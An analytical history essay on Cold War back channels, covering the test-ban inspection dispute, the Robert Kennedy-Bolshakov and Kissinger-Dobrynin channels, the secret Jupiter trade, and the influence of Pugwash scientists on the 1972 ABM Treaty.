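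On 20 January the two leaders' letters became public. Two days later Foster said that the release might have changed the nature of the exchange, according to the State Department's record of the meeting. Anyone could now see how far apart the numbers were, and critics of either leader would have seen any concession he made. On 31 January Fedorenko ended the private talks and sent the issue back to the conference in Geneva. According to the State Department, American officials thought that Moscow still wanted a treaty and was hoping other delegations would press Washington to give way.

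According to Wittner, Khrushchev thought Kennedy would accept two to four inspections and persuaded the other Soviet leaders to agree to two or three. He felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more. Wiesner recalled that Khrushchev later told an American reporter he had not dared go back to the Politburo, because its members would have said Kennedy was "playing me for a fool". The quotation is second-hand, but it explains why the two sides still disagreed after the Americans had lowered their demand. In a joint letter of 15 April 1963, Kennedy and Macmillan asked for seven inspections against Khrushchev's three. Burr and Montford found that Kennedy would have considered six or even five.

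The misunderstanding was only one obstacle. Khrushchev believed that inspectors would be spies, and Kennedy feared that the Senate would reject a treaty. In May Dobrynin asked Rusk whether Kennedy could win the Senate's consent to a treaty with two or three inspections if he staked all his prestige on it. Rusk replied that Kennedy could not in good conscience recommend such a treaty, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Soviet Ambassador*.

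The two sides also disagreed about what an inspection would involve. In January the Americans described a search of perhaps 700 to 800 square kilometres from low-flying aircraft and on foot, with drilling if necessary. Khrushchev wanted to settle the quota first, while Kennedy and Macmillan wanted to settle most of the other terms first. Wiesner warned in *Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher, February 12* that some of these issues could not be finally resolved until someone put them into treaty language.

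### Cousins, the speech and a smaller treaty

Rusk and other officials turned again to Cousins. Kennedy, who no longer trusted his earlier go-between, the Soviet intelligence officer Georgi Bolshakov, saw Cousins for eighty minutes on 12 March and telephoned him the day before he left. In April Cousins spent six hours with Khrushchev at his country retreat and found him angry, especially about the inspections. According to Wittner, Khrushchev had by the end accepted Kennedy's explanation that there had been "an honest misunderstanding", and said the next move was Kennedy's.

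This account rests on Cousins's own memoir, and Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, plainly admires him. Cousins seems to have calmed Khrushchev but did not change Khrushchev's position on inspections. By the time Rusk and Dobrynin met in May, Khrushchev had answered the joint letter by repeating that inspection was unnecessary and amounted to espionage. Dobrynin said that the leaders in Moscow were arguing over whether they could reach any agreement with the United States. Rusk suggested that, as a first step, both sides could ratify a ban on atmospheric tests while they kept negotiating about underground ones.

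Cousins had more influence in Washington. He urged Kennedy to give a speech that would change relations with the Soviet Union, and Kennedy had him work with the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, who drew on Cousins's draft. On 10 June, at American University, Kennedy called for a fresh start on a test ban. He also announced that he was halting American tests in the atmosphere and that senior envoys would meet in Moscow. Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger wrote that the State Department would never have proposed such a speech on its own.

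Wittner calls the speech the catalyst for the treaty, but it cannot have produced the Moscow talks, because Kennedy announced them in it. In April, he and Macmillan had offered through their ambassadors to send senior envoys. Khrushchev praised the speech warmly, and it may have made him more willing to accept some agreement once the envoys arrived.

On 15 July, the first day in Moscow, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. Harriman and Lord Hailsham, the British envoy, turned to a ban covering the atmosphere, outer space and the sea. Countries could check it from outside one another's borders, so they did not need to agree on an inspection quota. The Americans and British had published a text for such a ban in August 1962, as an alternative to a full ban. On 17 July the Americans and British gave up a clause allowing peaceful explosions, and the Soviet side accepted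 one allowing a country to withdraw. The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July, their governments signed it on 5 August, and the Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

Wiesner remembered that Kennedy was disappointed not to get a full ban. After the treaty, Kennedy toured the country, met widespread enthusiasm, and came back thinking that he would have fought harder for a full ban had he known about it.

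### What a written number would have changed

The Dean-Kuznetsov contact affected positions in two opposite ways. Soon after it, Khrushchev returned to the principle of inspection, possibly because he thought the United States would accept a small number. Then the correction made him feel deceived and made it harder for him to offer more, which counts as a backfire. The black boxes did less harm. Both governments went on discussing them, and in April Kennedy and Macmillan called the difference over the stations fairly narrow, but a private statement could not replace inspectors that one government insisted on. Cousins repaired some of the ill feeling and helped bring about the speech. There is too little evidence to judge the effect of Wiesner's conversation.

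If Dean had handed Kuznetsov a sheet of paper reading "eight to ten obligatory inspections a year" on 7 November, it could have reached Khrushchev six weeks before he wrote to Kennedy. The paper would have been harder to disown than speech, as Dulles had found with Stassen's memorandum. But Dean's secrecy kept the number private for only about ten weeks, until newspapers published Kennedy's letter, so putting it in writing would have done Washington little harm.

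Timerbaev's question to Akalovsky shows that a spoken read-back is not enough. Their exchange was between subordinates, left no paper that Khrushchev would have seen, and covered only the second meeting, while the Soviet claim concerned the first. A better check would have been an unsigned note from Kuznetsov after 30 October recording what he thought Dean had meant by a small number. If he had written "two to four", Dean could have corrected it in a day, and either government could still have denied the note. The note would also have needed to say whether the inspections were by right or by invitation, and how many black boxes went with them.

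Even if Khrushchev had known from the start that the Americans wanted eight inspections, the two sides would probably not have agreed on a comprehensive ban. Thompson had expected him to allow almost none, and he might never have offered three. But knowing the correct number would have prevented the charge of bad faith and left both leaders freer to bargain. Wiesner thought five would have been a good compromise, and Kennedy was willing to consider it. Khrushchev, who had already told his colleagues that three would be enough, never tested whether Kennedy would go that low.

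## Private lines between leaders: Cuba and the missile talks

In 1962 Khrushchev had to infer Kennedy's position on inspections from reports of what an American negotiator had said. A back channel is meant to remove that guesswork, because the messenger, often the leader's brother or closest aide, speaks with the leader's authority. The messenger can bring back an answer in days because no committee has to approve it. The leader can also make an offer without first resolving disagreements among his departments, and he has fewer people to suspect if it leaks.

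The people a leader leaves out of a private channel are often the ones who would have caught a mistake. Specialists don't read the text before the two sides agree on it. Each side keeps its own notes, or sometimes only one side does. Ministers, legislators and allies hear about the bargain only when it is finished, and may feel no duty to defend it.

### Robert Kennedy and Georgi Bolshakov

Georgi Bolshakov was an officer in the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, who served as a press attaché at the embassy in Washington. A journalist named Holeman carried messages between him and Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, and introduced the two men in May 1961, according to Time. They talked on a park bench near the Justice Department. Bolshakov recalled Kennedy saying he presumed that Bolshakov would find a way to get "truthful firsthand information" to Khrushchev, according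 to an article by Evan Thomas excerpted in Hot Air's *We may owe our lives to a back channel with Russia* (2017). Kennedy and Bolshakov met at least 35 times over the next 19 months, according to Slate's *JFK’s Russian Conspiracy* (2017).

The first conversation lasted five hours. According to the Atlantic Council's *Thinking Global*, Bolshakov reported to Moscow that the president was ready for a summit, feared that Khrushchev thought him weak, did not want to negotiate over the status of Berlin, and wanted a nuclear test ban above all. Robert Kennedy reportedly also hinted that the United States could accept fewer inspections than it was demanding. He learned very little in return, because Moscow had decided beforehand which subjects Bolshakov could raise and how. He came away wrongly believing that Khrushchev had accepted the president's conditions for the summit. When the two leaders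 met in Vienna that June, they made no progress on a test ban.

Robert Kennedy, unlike Bolshakov, could improvise, so the president disclosed his hopes and part of his fallback position to a man who had no power to disclose Khrushchev's. Such an exchange may still be worthwhile for a government that wants its rival to know its mind, but it was a poor way to find out what the rival would accept.

In 1962 Bolshakov used the channel to pass on assurances that the Soviet Union was sending only defensive weapons to Cuba, while Soviet ships were bringing nuclear missiles that could reach American cities. He may not have known the truth himself. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, repeated the falsehood officially on 18 October, when he told Kennedy that Moscow was supplying "exclusively defensive armaments", according to Russian records that Hershberg introduces in *New Evidence on the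 Cuban Missile Crisis*. Kennedy had photographs of the missile sites in his desk drawer, but he answered that he took such statements on trust, without mentioning what he knew.

The lie damaged Bolshakov's channel more than Gromyko's, because a government has to keep dealing with a foreign minister who has misled it but has no reason to keep using a private go-between whose messages it cannot believe.

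The Soviet leaders had also used the prospect of negotiation as a distraction. In September Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would leave Berlin alone until after the American congressional elections and then continue the dialogue, probably in the second half of November. Anastas Mikoyan, a senior member of the Soviet leadership, told Fidel Castro on 4 November that the talk of Berlin had been "a diversionary maneuver" and that Moscow had not intended to settle the question then. Newspapers and officials in Washington did worry about Berlin. A government that receives a sounding therefore has to consider whether the sender might be using it to draw attention away from something else.

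### The missiles in Turkey

The United States had nuclear missiles, called Jupiters, in Turkey, a NATO ally on the Soviet border. The American Interest's *The Dangers of Back Channels* (2017) says that Robert Kennedy's associates, not Kennedy himself as in a popular version of the story, spoke to Bolshakov on 23 October 1962, the day after the president announced a naval blockade of Cuba. They seem to have conveyed an offer, which the president had not authorised, to exchange the Jupiters for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. If so, the Soviet leaders may have heard that Washington would make the trade when the president had not yet decided to.

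By 27 October Kennedy was close to deciding. Khrushchev had demanded the trade, and Kennedy told his advisers, "We're going to have to take our weapons out of Turkey." Llewellyn Thompson, who had recently returned from Moscow, surprised the room by disagreeing. *The Kremlinologist*, a biography by his daughters (Thompson and Thompson, 2018), reports that he still believed the Soviets would withdraw without a trade. Kennedy's letter to Khrushchev that day offered only to end the blockade and promise not to invade Cuba. Robert Kennedy privately told Dobrynin that the United States would also remove the Jupiters once the Soviet missiles had left Cuba, but not as a public exchange. The next day Khrushchev announced that he was withdrawing his missiles.

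An open trade would have shown NATO governments that Washington might give up weapons on an ally's soil to protect itself, and it would have come ten days before the congressional elections. Kennedy could promise to remove the missiles from Turkey because he could deny having made the promise. Khrushchev had reason to believe it because the president's brother had made it in person and, as Trager's argument would suggest, because publishing it would have hurt the Kennedys badly. Khrushchev could also easily check whether the missiles had left, and they were gone by the following spring.

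By the test used here, the channel advanced an understanding. Kennedy offered the pledge not to invade and the Jupiter promise together, so it is impossible to know whether the Jupiter promise was necessary. Thompson may have been right that the pledge would have been enough.

The secrecy hurt Khrushchev because he could not show his critics the one concession that would have made the outcome look like a trade, so he appeared to have backed down. It also hurt his relations with Castro, who was furious that Khrushchev had agreed to remove the missiles without consulting him.

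The American public also drew a lesson from an incomplete story. Secretary of State Rusk often said that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and the other fellow had blinked. According to Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains declassified records, no such standoff took place at sea. The Soviet ships turned back more than 500 nautical miles from the blockade line. The ten letters that Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged during the crisis do not mention the Jupiter promise. In 1989 Theodore Sorensen admitted that he had cut the explicit account of the deal from Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir of the crisis while editing it.

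For more than a quarter of a century, Americans could reasonably believe that Kennedy had won by standing firm, although he had also made a secret trade. A later president who openly proposed a similar trade would have looked weaker than Kennedy for doing much the same thing. Such secrecy harms future negotiations, and the people who decide to keep a deal secret have little reason to take that harm into account.

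Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin kept meeting. In the spring of 1963 Dobrynin brought an unofficial letter from Khrushchev so harsh that Kennedy refused to accept it. Refusing a private letter is less insulting than rejecting a formal note, but this one included a threat to shoot down the American spy planes still flying over Cuba. On 5 April the president, his brother, Rusk, Thompson and the national security adviser discussed how to respond. They considered sending a special envoy under a cover story, and agreed that only the people in the room would know his mission was serious.

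### Kissinger and Dobrynin: four months of drafts

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union opened in Helsinki in November 1969. Gerard Smith led the American delegation and Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet one. By the end of 1970 the talks were stuck. Soviet leaders, after years of warnings from scientists about the dangers of missile defence, wanted a treaty limiting anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems first. Nixon wanted limits on offensive missiles at the same time. The Soviet Union was quickly building land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and Nixon thought that the planned American defence system, Safeguard, was his best means of getting it to stop.

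Nixon already had another way to reach Moscow. In February 1969 he had told Dobrynin that he wanted a direct line between the White House and the Soviet leaders, and Kissinger had met the ambassador privately ever since. Kissinger's own record of their meeting on 9 January 1971, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, shows that he proposed an ABM agreement coupled with a freeze on new land-based missiles. He said submarines might need "some special provision". When Dobrynin asked how that would work, Kissinger replied that he had no specific proposal.

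In *Nixon and Arms Control*, Garrity and Mahan use Nixon's secret tape recordings to reconstruct what followed. By 10 February Dobrynin had confirmed that the Politburo agreed in principle to link the two subjects. He and Kissinger then exchanged drafts of a letter between Nixon and the Soviet premier, Kosygin. Kissinger described each version to Nixon in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, written that March. The table gives the wording of the freeze in those drafts and in the public statement.

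| Text, 1971 | What the freeze would cover | When it would take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kissinger's draft, 17 February | Launchers for land-based missiles | No new construction from 1 April 1971, and no completions after 1 January 1972 |
| Soviet draft, 12 March | Strategic offensive weapons in general | To be discussed only after an ABM agreement |
| Soviet draft, 15 March | No freeze mentioned | No date |
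| Kissinger's draft, 15 March | All strategic offensive missile launchers, including those on submarines | On a date to be agreed |
| Joint draft, 16 March | "Strategic offensive weapons" | On a date to be agreed |
| Public statement, 20 May | "Certain measures" on offensive weapons | Together with an ABM agreement |

The wording became vaguer as the two men came closer to agreement. Dobrynin had said his leaders could not easily consider specific dates before the Communist Party congress that spring, and a shorter text was easier to approve. Kissinger told Nixon that the phrase "strategic offensive weapons" did not change the substance. He warned that the Soviets might use it to count American bombers and aircraft based in Europe, but not that they might leave out submarines.

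Moscow then accepted a freeze in principle but wanted to discuss the details after an ABM agreement. According to the Office of the Historian, Kissinger wrote a different version in the margin of the Soviet note, in which the two sides would finish both subjects "simultaneously". He and Dobrynin argued over this point until the week of the announcement.

Meanwhile, the official talks overtook the private ones. On 4 May Semenov told Smith over dinner that the Soviet Union might link a missile freeze to an ABM agreement, and the following Sunday he spent five hours on a boat going into detail. Smith had never heard of Kissinger's offer, so he reported this to Washington as a new Soviet proposal. On 11 May Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin and complained that "our channel is not working properly". The transcript, which the State Department has published, shows that the American government now had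 to give Semenov an official answer, and Kissinger could not tell his colleagues Moscow's real position without revealing how he knew it. Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority to propose anything and had probably just talked too much.

Nixon and Kissinger suspected a trick. They had complained on tape in March that the Soviets had Nixon's draft letter and were "feeling out whether Smith is willing to give more", according to Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear policy. Testing Smith this way would have made sense, because a government that knows about both channels can compare the offers in each, while a delegation that knows about only one may concede something its own side has already refused.

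On 12 and 13 May Kissinger asked Dobrynin to change one verb in the draft, which had the two sides "discussing" a freeze. He wanted them to "elaborate" or "work on" it. Dobrynin answered that going back to Moscow for this would take another two weeks, and offered to accept an oral note confirming that the two agreements would be finished together. Nixon was unhappy that he could not get anything more formal, but agreed. He read the joint statement on television at noon on 20 May, as the Soviet government released it in Moscow.

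### Telling the people who would have to finish the job

Kissinger told Smith over breakfast on 19 May, the day before the announcement. Smith wrote in a note, also published by the Office of the Historian, that he thought the product was good and was not interested in the process. He also told Kissinger that the drafting was loose and that he could take no responsibility for it. Smith wrote that Kissinger understood "and said he knew who would be blamed if anything went wrong."

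Secretary of State William Rogers took it worse. Nixon had promised him that there would be no more meetings with Dobrynin without his knowledge, and Rogers told the White House chief of staff that he didn't need to be involved but had to be informed. Nixon had prepared for this by vaguely mentioning "writing a letter or something" to Rogers on 26 February, and he now used that remark to claim that he had consulted him. The deception continued after the breakthrough. In February 1972, shortly before Dobrynin was due to meet Rogers, Kissinger briefed the ambassador on what Rogers did and did not know. Dobrynin reported to Moscow that this was a "unique situation", according to Burr (2007), in *Kissinger Conspired with Soviet Ambassador*.

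The two governments began to disagree about the announcement almost at once. The Russian text used "treaty" where the English had "agreement", and Kissinger had to get Dobrynin to confirm that the English version was authentic. Days later the Soviet delegation in Vienna said it would discuss the freeze only after the two sides had fully negotiated an ABM agreement, which was the position Kissinger thought he had spent four months overcoming. Garrity and Mahan conclude that the talks then bogged down because the two sides disagreed about what the back channel had decided. The two governments needed nearly another year to turn the announcement into agreements they could sign.

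### The submarines

The hardest item to repair was the question of submarine missiles, which Kissinger had left vague on 9 January. In a 1986 interview with GBH, the Boston public broadcaster, Smith said Kissinger had told Dobrynin that the United States would accept a deal with or without them. The Soviets preferred a deal without them because their submarine force was growing and the American one was not.

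By early 1972 Washington wanted the freeze to include submarines. Dobrynin, saying he was only thinking out loud, described three "intellectual" possibilities to Kissinger: no limit on submarines, a limit on their number, or a limit on the total number of missiles, which each side could divide between land and sea. The ambassador was testing Kissinger's reaction through the back channel and could have disowned all three. According to the State Department, he reported on 6 April that Moscow had studied the matter and found it "very difficult" to include submarines.

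Kissinger flew secretly to Moscow later that month and brought back terms that did include them. The Soviet Union could have up to 62 modern missile submarines with 950 launchers. The United States had 41 submarines with 656 missiles, according to *Special SALT Briefing Notes*, which Kissinger's office prepared for the summit. Smith thought the difference mattered little militarily, because American submarines were better and could stay on patrol longer, but he did not want the president to sign an agreement that looked so unequal. When he tried to improve the terms at a National Security Council meeting, Kissinger replied that Smith had drafted the relevant letter himself. Smith said that someone had changed it since he approved it, and Nixon broke in with "Bullshit!"

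The Soviets could reach the limit of 62 submarines only by scrapping older missiles as new submarines entered service, so the number they were assumed to have already was crucial. On 21 May, the day before the summit began, Kissinger cabled Smith that the United States could not accept a starting figure of 48. In *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, he asked for 41 to 43, which he said was closer to the real number. Starting from 42 instead of 48 would have meant that the Soviets had to scrap older missiles for 20 new submarines rather than 14 to reach the limit. Kissinger also wanted the limit of 950 missiles to include any modern missile on any submarine, so that the Soviets could not put new missiles in old boats without counting them.

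Smith was in Helsinki trying to turn these conditions into treaty language while Nixon was in Moscow. He replied that it was "easier to state these conditions than to spell out a formulation" that anyone could explain logically. The two governments avoided the argument over submarines by counting launchers. The protocol they signed on 26 May allowed the Soviet Union 740 launchers on nuclear-powered submarines before it had to begin scrapping older launchers, so it would have to scrap 210 to reach 950. They signed the ABM Treaty the same day, along with a five-year Interim Agreement freezing offensive missile launchers.

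Even then the White House was not sure what it had settled. Smith asked for a paper setting out exactly what the two sides had agreed about submarines. He sent back the first version because it contradicted itself, and accepted the fifth.

### Smith and Garthoff against Kissinger

Smith thought the back channel had also wasted time. He told GBH that the bargain of May 1971 was the same one the delegations had been discussing the previous October. The record supports him only in part. The Soviet government formally proposed an ABM agreement by itself in December 1970, and its drafts of March 1971 still put the ABM agreement first. Moscow may have been bargaining, but if the deal was available in October, the Soviets had withdrawn it by the time Kissinger made his offer.

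Semenov's dinner with Smith may be weaker evidence than it first seems. It shows that the official channel could carry the same terms, but Moscow had by then been considering Kissinger's proposal for almost four months, and Semenov may have been repeating what he had heard of it.

Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official on Smith's delegation, made a more careful criticism. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he granted that the private talks "did succeed in finding a new basis" for the negotiations, but he did not doubt that the delegations could have done much the same if Washington had let them explore the same ideas. In one case, he told GBH, the delegation asked for authority to add a ban on producing missiles with several independently aimed warheads (MIRVs) to its existing proposal, and Washington refused. Without that ban the proposal was plainly unacceptable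 to the Soviets, because the Americans had already tested such missiles and could have gone on making them.

According to Smith, Dobrynin asked Kissinger in 1971 whether an agreement would have to cover MIRVs, and Kissinger indicated that it would not. Smith called this the death knell for a ban. He also conceded that neither government had wanted one very much, so the exchange probably did not prevent a treaty. But Kissinger and Dobrynin had used the back channel to settle one of the most important questions in the talks for good, without hearing the delegation's case.

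Kissinger defended himself in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* (2007), writing that at least 90 percent of the SALT negotiations went through normal channels and that he and Dobrynin stepped in only to break deadlocks. His proposals mostly came from options that government experts had already prepared, and the committee on arms control had met more than fifty times in Nixon's first term. He also thought secrecy had made the departments more flexible. While they did not know about the channel, they moved towards positions they thought Moscow might accept, because nobody wanted to be blamed for a failure. Once they knew he would break the deadlocks, they took extreme positions and left him to make the concessions.

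This last argument is his strongest, and it gives reason to doubt Garthoff. A delegation with permission to explore might have found the same bargain, only for the Pentagon or the State Department to block it. Kissinger's 90 percent figure is less persuasive, because the wording of the freeze and the treatment of submarines were both in the other 10 percent. Dobrynin had noticed the weakness by February 1971, when he cabled that Kissinger was wary of discussing details without professional expertise and feared being "caught flat-footed". Dobrynin could consult the Foreign Ministry's specialists about the secret talks, while Kissinger kept them secret from the State Department.

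Kissinger also claimed that he and Dobrynin never had a misunderstanding, although each took his own notes. The two men may have understood each other, but the quarrel over the May announcement showed that there were misunderstandings among the officials who had to apply their words. Even so, later presidents observed the Interim Agreement after it lapsed, including some who had campaigned against the idea behind it. Kissinger admitted that "the procedural and human cost was high" and did not recommend the arrangement as a precedent.

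Kissinger could have kept most of the secrecy with less harm. When Dobrynin thought out loud about submarines in early 1972, Kissinger sent the three options to Smith and told him that nobody else had them, according to the Office of the Historian. If he had shown Smith the draft letters a year earlier, one more person would have known about the channel, and Smith would almost certainly have asked in February 1971 whether the freeze covered submarines.

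## Scientists' meetings and the treaty limiting missile defence

When Kissinger made his offer to Dobrynin in January 1971, the Soviet government had already proposed a treaty that would limit only missile defence. Three and a half years earlier, Kosygin had told McNamara that defence was moral. Scientists from the two countries had been discussing nuclear weapons since 1957, and some of them later claimed some of the credit for the change in the Soviet position. This is the standard example of successful Track II talks. There is strong evidence that American scientists persuaded some of their Soviet colleagues, but much less evidence that those colleagues persuaded the Soviet leaders.

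### Who came, who chose them and who read the results

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test exposed a Japanese fishing crew to radioactive fallout, and one of them died. The next year Albert Einstein, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and nine other scientists called on their colleagues to meet and discuss the danger. In July 1957 twenty-two scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, on the estate of the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton, who paid for the conference. By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one Pugwash conference, according to *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020).

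A Continuing Committee ran the Pugwash conferences and chose the guests, often on personal recommendation. From 1958 it had three members each from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. Western critics called Pugwash naive or a communist front, so the senior American and British members sought scientists with differing politics, including some with ties to their governments. The committee also broke with Eaton, whom many Americans considered pro-Soviet.

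Soviet scientists needed their government's permission to attend the meetings. Spencer (2007), in *Pugwash and the Bomb*, writes that Moscow refused to let some of them go and sent the others with an "interpreter" who watched them and sometimes changed what they said. The physicist Andrei Sakharov could not attend until Mikhail Gorbachev released him from internal exile in 1986. In the early years, the Soviet government hoped to use the conferences for propaganda and tried to dictate what its delegation argued. The scientists therefore had to stay close to the official position to keep their places, but also depart from it often enough for Westerners to believe they wanted a compromise. The government had relaxed its control somewhat by the mid-1960s, but it still followed the meetings closely.

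The debates were private, but after each conference the committee published a statement of the main findings. According to Kraft and colleagues, it also sent about 850 free copies of the proceedings to participants, heads of state and others. Participants briefed officials when they got home. Western governments at first thought Pugwash politically unreliable, but by 1967 its secretary general, Joseph Rotblat, could describe it as a channel through which "ideas could be ventilated before they were taken up officially".

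By then the conferences had become too big for detailed argument; the one in London in 1962 had 175 participants. *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig 1996) concludes that scientists needed smaller, more effective meetings to influence policy. Participants at the Moscow conference of 1960 had suggested a US-Soviet study group on arms control. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led the American side from 1962 until the project ended in 1975. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992) dates the group's first meeting to 1965. Soviet officials attended a meeting in December 1967, so that meeting, at least, was Track 1.5.

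### Why a defence might be both beatable and provocative

The argument against missile defence began in the United States. In the 1950s Jerome Wiesner, later Kennedy's science adviser, helped run a secret government study of nuclear attack. The study convinced him that no defence could spare Americans terrible losses as long as the Soviet Union tried to match every American effort. The idea that defences could make war more likely took longer to explain.

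Suppose two rivals have 1,000 single-warhead missiles each, and whichever side strikes first destroys 80% of the other's missiles on the ground. The victim has 200 left. Without defences, those 200 warheads will land on the attacker's cities, and that prospect should deter the attack. But if each side has 200 interceptors that never miss, none of the surviving warheads get through. The side that strikes first then escapes retaliation, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire before the other does.

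A country can also respond to interceptors in peacetime by building more missiles. If a first strike still destroyed 80% of them, it would need 2,000 missiles for 400 to survive and 200 to get past the interceptors, so 200 interceptors would have led it to build a thousand more missiles.

A missile defence can be provocative even if it doesn't work. Real interceptors would often miss, and an attacker could fool them with countermeasures. But military planners cannot be sure how well a rival's system will perform, so they tend to assume that it works and build enough missiles to overwhelm it.

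Jack Ruina, an engineer, and Murray Gell-Mann, a physicist, raised missile defence at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, at the end of January 1964, in their paper *Ballistic Missile Defense and the Arms Race*. According to von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics*, American scientists told their Soviet counterparts that year that missile defences would fail against a determined opponent and set off a race between offence and defence. The Americans proposed a treaty to limit them.

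Few in Moscow were ready to agree. Soviet military planners in the mid-1960s still meant to strike first if they believed an American attack was coming, so they saw an advantage in a defence that could deal with a weakened retaliation. In November 1964 the Soviet Union paraded what appeared to be a new interceptor, known in the West as Galosh. Kosygin's outburst in 1967 suggests that the leaders still had not accepted the American argument, though he may only have been bargaining.

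### From the scientists to the Politburo

Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led the Soviet Pugwash group. Accounts of his views differ, but he seems to have been deeply sceptical in Udaipur and more sympathetic by the end of 1964. Two American scientists who knew him before and after attributed the change to informal meetings in between. If Adler's date for the study group is right, the group cannot have changed his mind, though it could have kept him and his colleagues talking about the problem afterwards.

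The other recurring name is Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet nuclear fusion programme. Rotblat remembered him as unusually outspoken. There is less evidence of when, or through whom, Artsimovich came to oppose missile defences. Von Hippel writes that the two men later helped persuade their government to accept the American scientists' position and so contributed to the 1972 treaty. The references that Physics Today printed with the article trace this claim to a footnote by Raymond Garthoff, the State Department official on Smith's delegation. Garthoff had no reason to exaggerate Pugwash's influence, but he was following the Soviet debate from the American side.

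The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has done the most to reconstruct that debate. Kraft and Sachse call his *Unarmed Forces* (1999) the only in-depth book on Pugwash in a single country. He shows that Soviet participants had personal or institutional links to the party leader Leonid Brezhnev, to Kosygin, and to the commission that handled arms control. Only a handful of people decided Soviet arms control policy, so a few conversations might have been enough to influence it. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence while a Soviet military official argued against them, and top officials in Moscow noticed the disagreement. One regular participant worked for the KGB and could have reported on the discussions directly.

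This evidence shows that the scientists had the opportunity to influence the leaders, but almost no record survives of what they told them. A reviewer at ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, appears to be Evangelista. He recalls working in the archives of the Academy, the Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry, and says that researchers have more recently told "a much richer story" of the Soviet side than he could. The newer research may turn up better evidence, but so far historians have had to infer most of the scientists' influence.

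The words Soviet officials used are some evidence of what they had learned from others. By the time of the talks, they were repeating, in public and to American negotiators, an argument they had been taught, that missile defences could upset the nuclear balance. But they may not have believed it, because a government that wants a deal has good reason to talk in the other side's terms.

The scientists themselves are more confident of their influence. In 1972 Millionshchikov listed six agreements that had drawn on proposals discussed at Pugwash, including the test-ban treaty and the ban on biological weapons. Spencer, a long-standing member of Canadian Pugwash, says she knows of no independent proof for most of them but considers the evidence on missile defence abundant. There is abundant evidence that the scientists changed their minds, but the evidence for the government's change of mind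 consists largely of later statements by people who took part or knew those who did.

### Rival explanations of the Soviet change

Evangelista and Adler agree that the idea started in the United States, and disagree mainly about how it reached the Soviet government. Evangelista argues that the scientists who talked across the border were essential, because they turned an American idea into advice that Soviet leaders heard from their own people. Adler puts more weight on what happened inside the United States, where a community of scientists, economists and strategists developed the theory and the government adopted it as the basis for negotiations. The theory then spread to Moscow. According to Kraft and Sachse, Adler compares Pugwash to a "switchboard".

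If Adler is right, Moscow should have taken up the idea of limiting missile defence mostly after Washington did. McNamara argued for this to Kosygin in person in 1967, before the negotiations began. But American scientists had not yet persuaded their own government. The administration was about to announce Sentinel, a light defence with fifteen sites in the continental United States and one each in Alaska and Hawaii. Nixon later turned it into Safeguard. When the talks opened, the Soviet Union was keener than the United States on a treaty covering only defences, which is more consistent with Evangelista's account.

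Adler lists several other reasons why the Soviet leaders wanted a treaty. They believed that the Americans were well ahead in technology, they saw that missiles with several warheads were coming, and they wanted an agreement that would recognise them as equals. A treaty on defences alone would have stopped Safeguard while the Soviet Union went on building missiles, so the Soviet leaders might well have proposed one even without Pugwash.

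Kubbig credits Pugwash and the study group together with a "major contribution" to the change in Soviet policy. He also stresses the limits of the large conferences, so some historians would call him the sceptic in this debate. He observes that the scientists' arguments were political as well as technical, covering whether missile defences were feasible and desirable and how the two countries wanted to live with each other.

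The simplest alternative explanation is that missile defence was expensive and the technology was weak. By 1972 the Soviet government was fairly pessimistic about its own projects, several of which had failed. If Brezhnev and Kosygin thought no defence would work, they could sign the treaty while giving up almost nothing militarily, and gain the arms-control success they wanted. If they still had hopes for the technology, a wish for better relations would probably not have persuaded them to give it up, and the warning that defences were dangerous would have mattered much more. The records do not show which they believed.

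The two explanations also overlap, because the leaders learned about the technology from scientists. Velikhov (1989), in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear‐Weapon‐Free World*, credits Soviet scientists with persuading the leadership to play down missile defence in the 1970s and 1980s. But Soviet physicists could work out for themselves that interceptors would miss, so if they needed the Americans at all, it was for the idea that a successful defence would be dangerous.

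Even that idea could reach the Soviet Union without a conference. Soviet readers had access to American journals and congressional hearings, and some Soviet citizens came to oppose missile defence through reading and reflection. Sakharov, one of these opponents, had never been to Pugwash. Spencer points out that Sakharov had known Artsimovich for years without seeing him as a possible ally on the subject. Evangelista answers that people who reached this view alone had unusually independent minds. Most Soviet scientists would have been more willing to believe it from an American colleague they trusted, who could explain why limits were also in the Soviet interest.

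### Six claims and a rough estimate

Supporters of unofficial talks generally have to show some combination of six things before the talks deserve credit for an agreement. The table compares each with the evidence on missile defence.

| Claim about the talks | Evidence in this case |
|---|---|
| They produced a new idea | None, because the Americans arrived with it |
| They changed the participants' views | Strong for Millionshchikov, and probably true of others |
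| Those views would not have changed otherwise | Weak, since some Soviet critics reached the same view alone |
| The participants passed the idea on to their government and changed its policy | Weak, because good access is on record but the advice is not |
| They made the governments readier to trust each other, through shared information and personal ties | Strong for ties between scientists, but no sign that governments exchanged their plans this way |
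| They led to better terms that both sides could accept | Weak, since the treaty improved relations but did little to slow the arms race |

So Pugwash passed on an idea here rather than inventing one. The links between the scientists and the treaty are the weakest.

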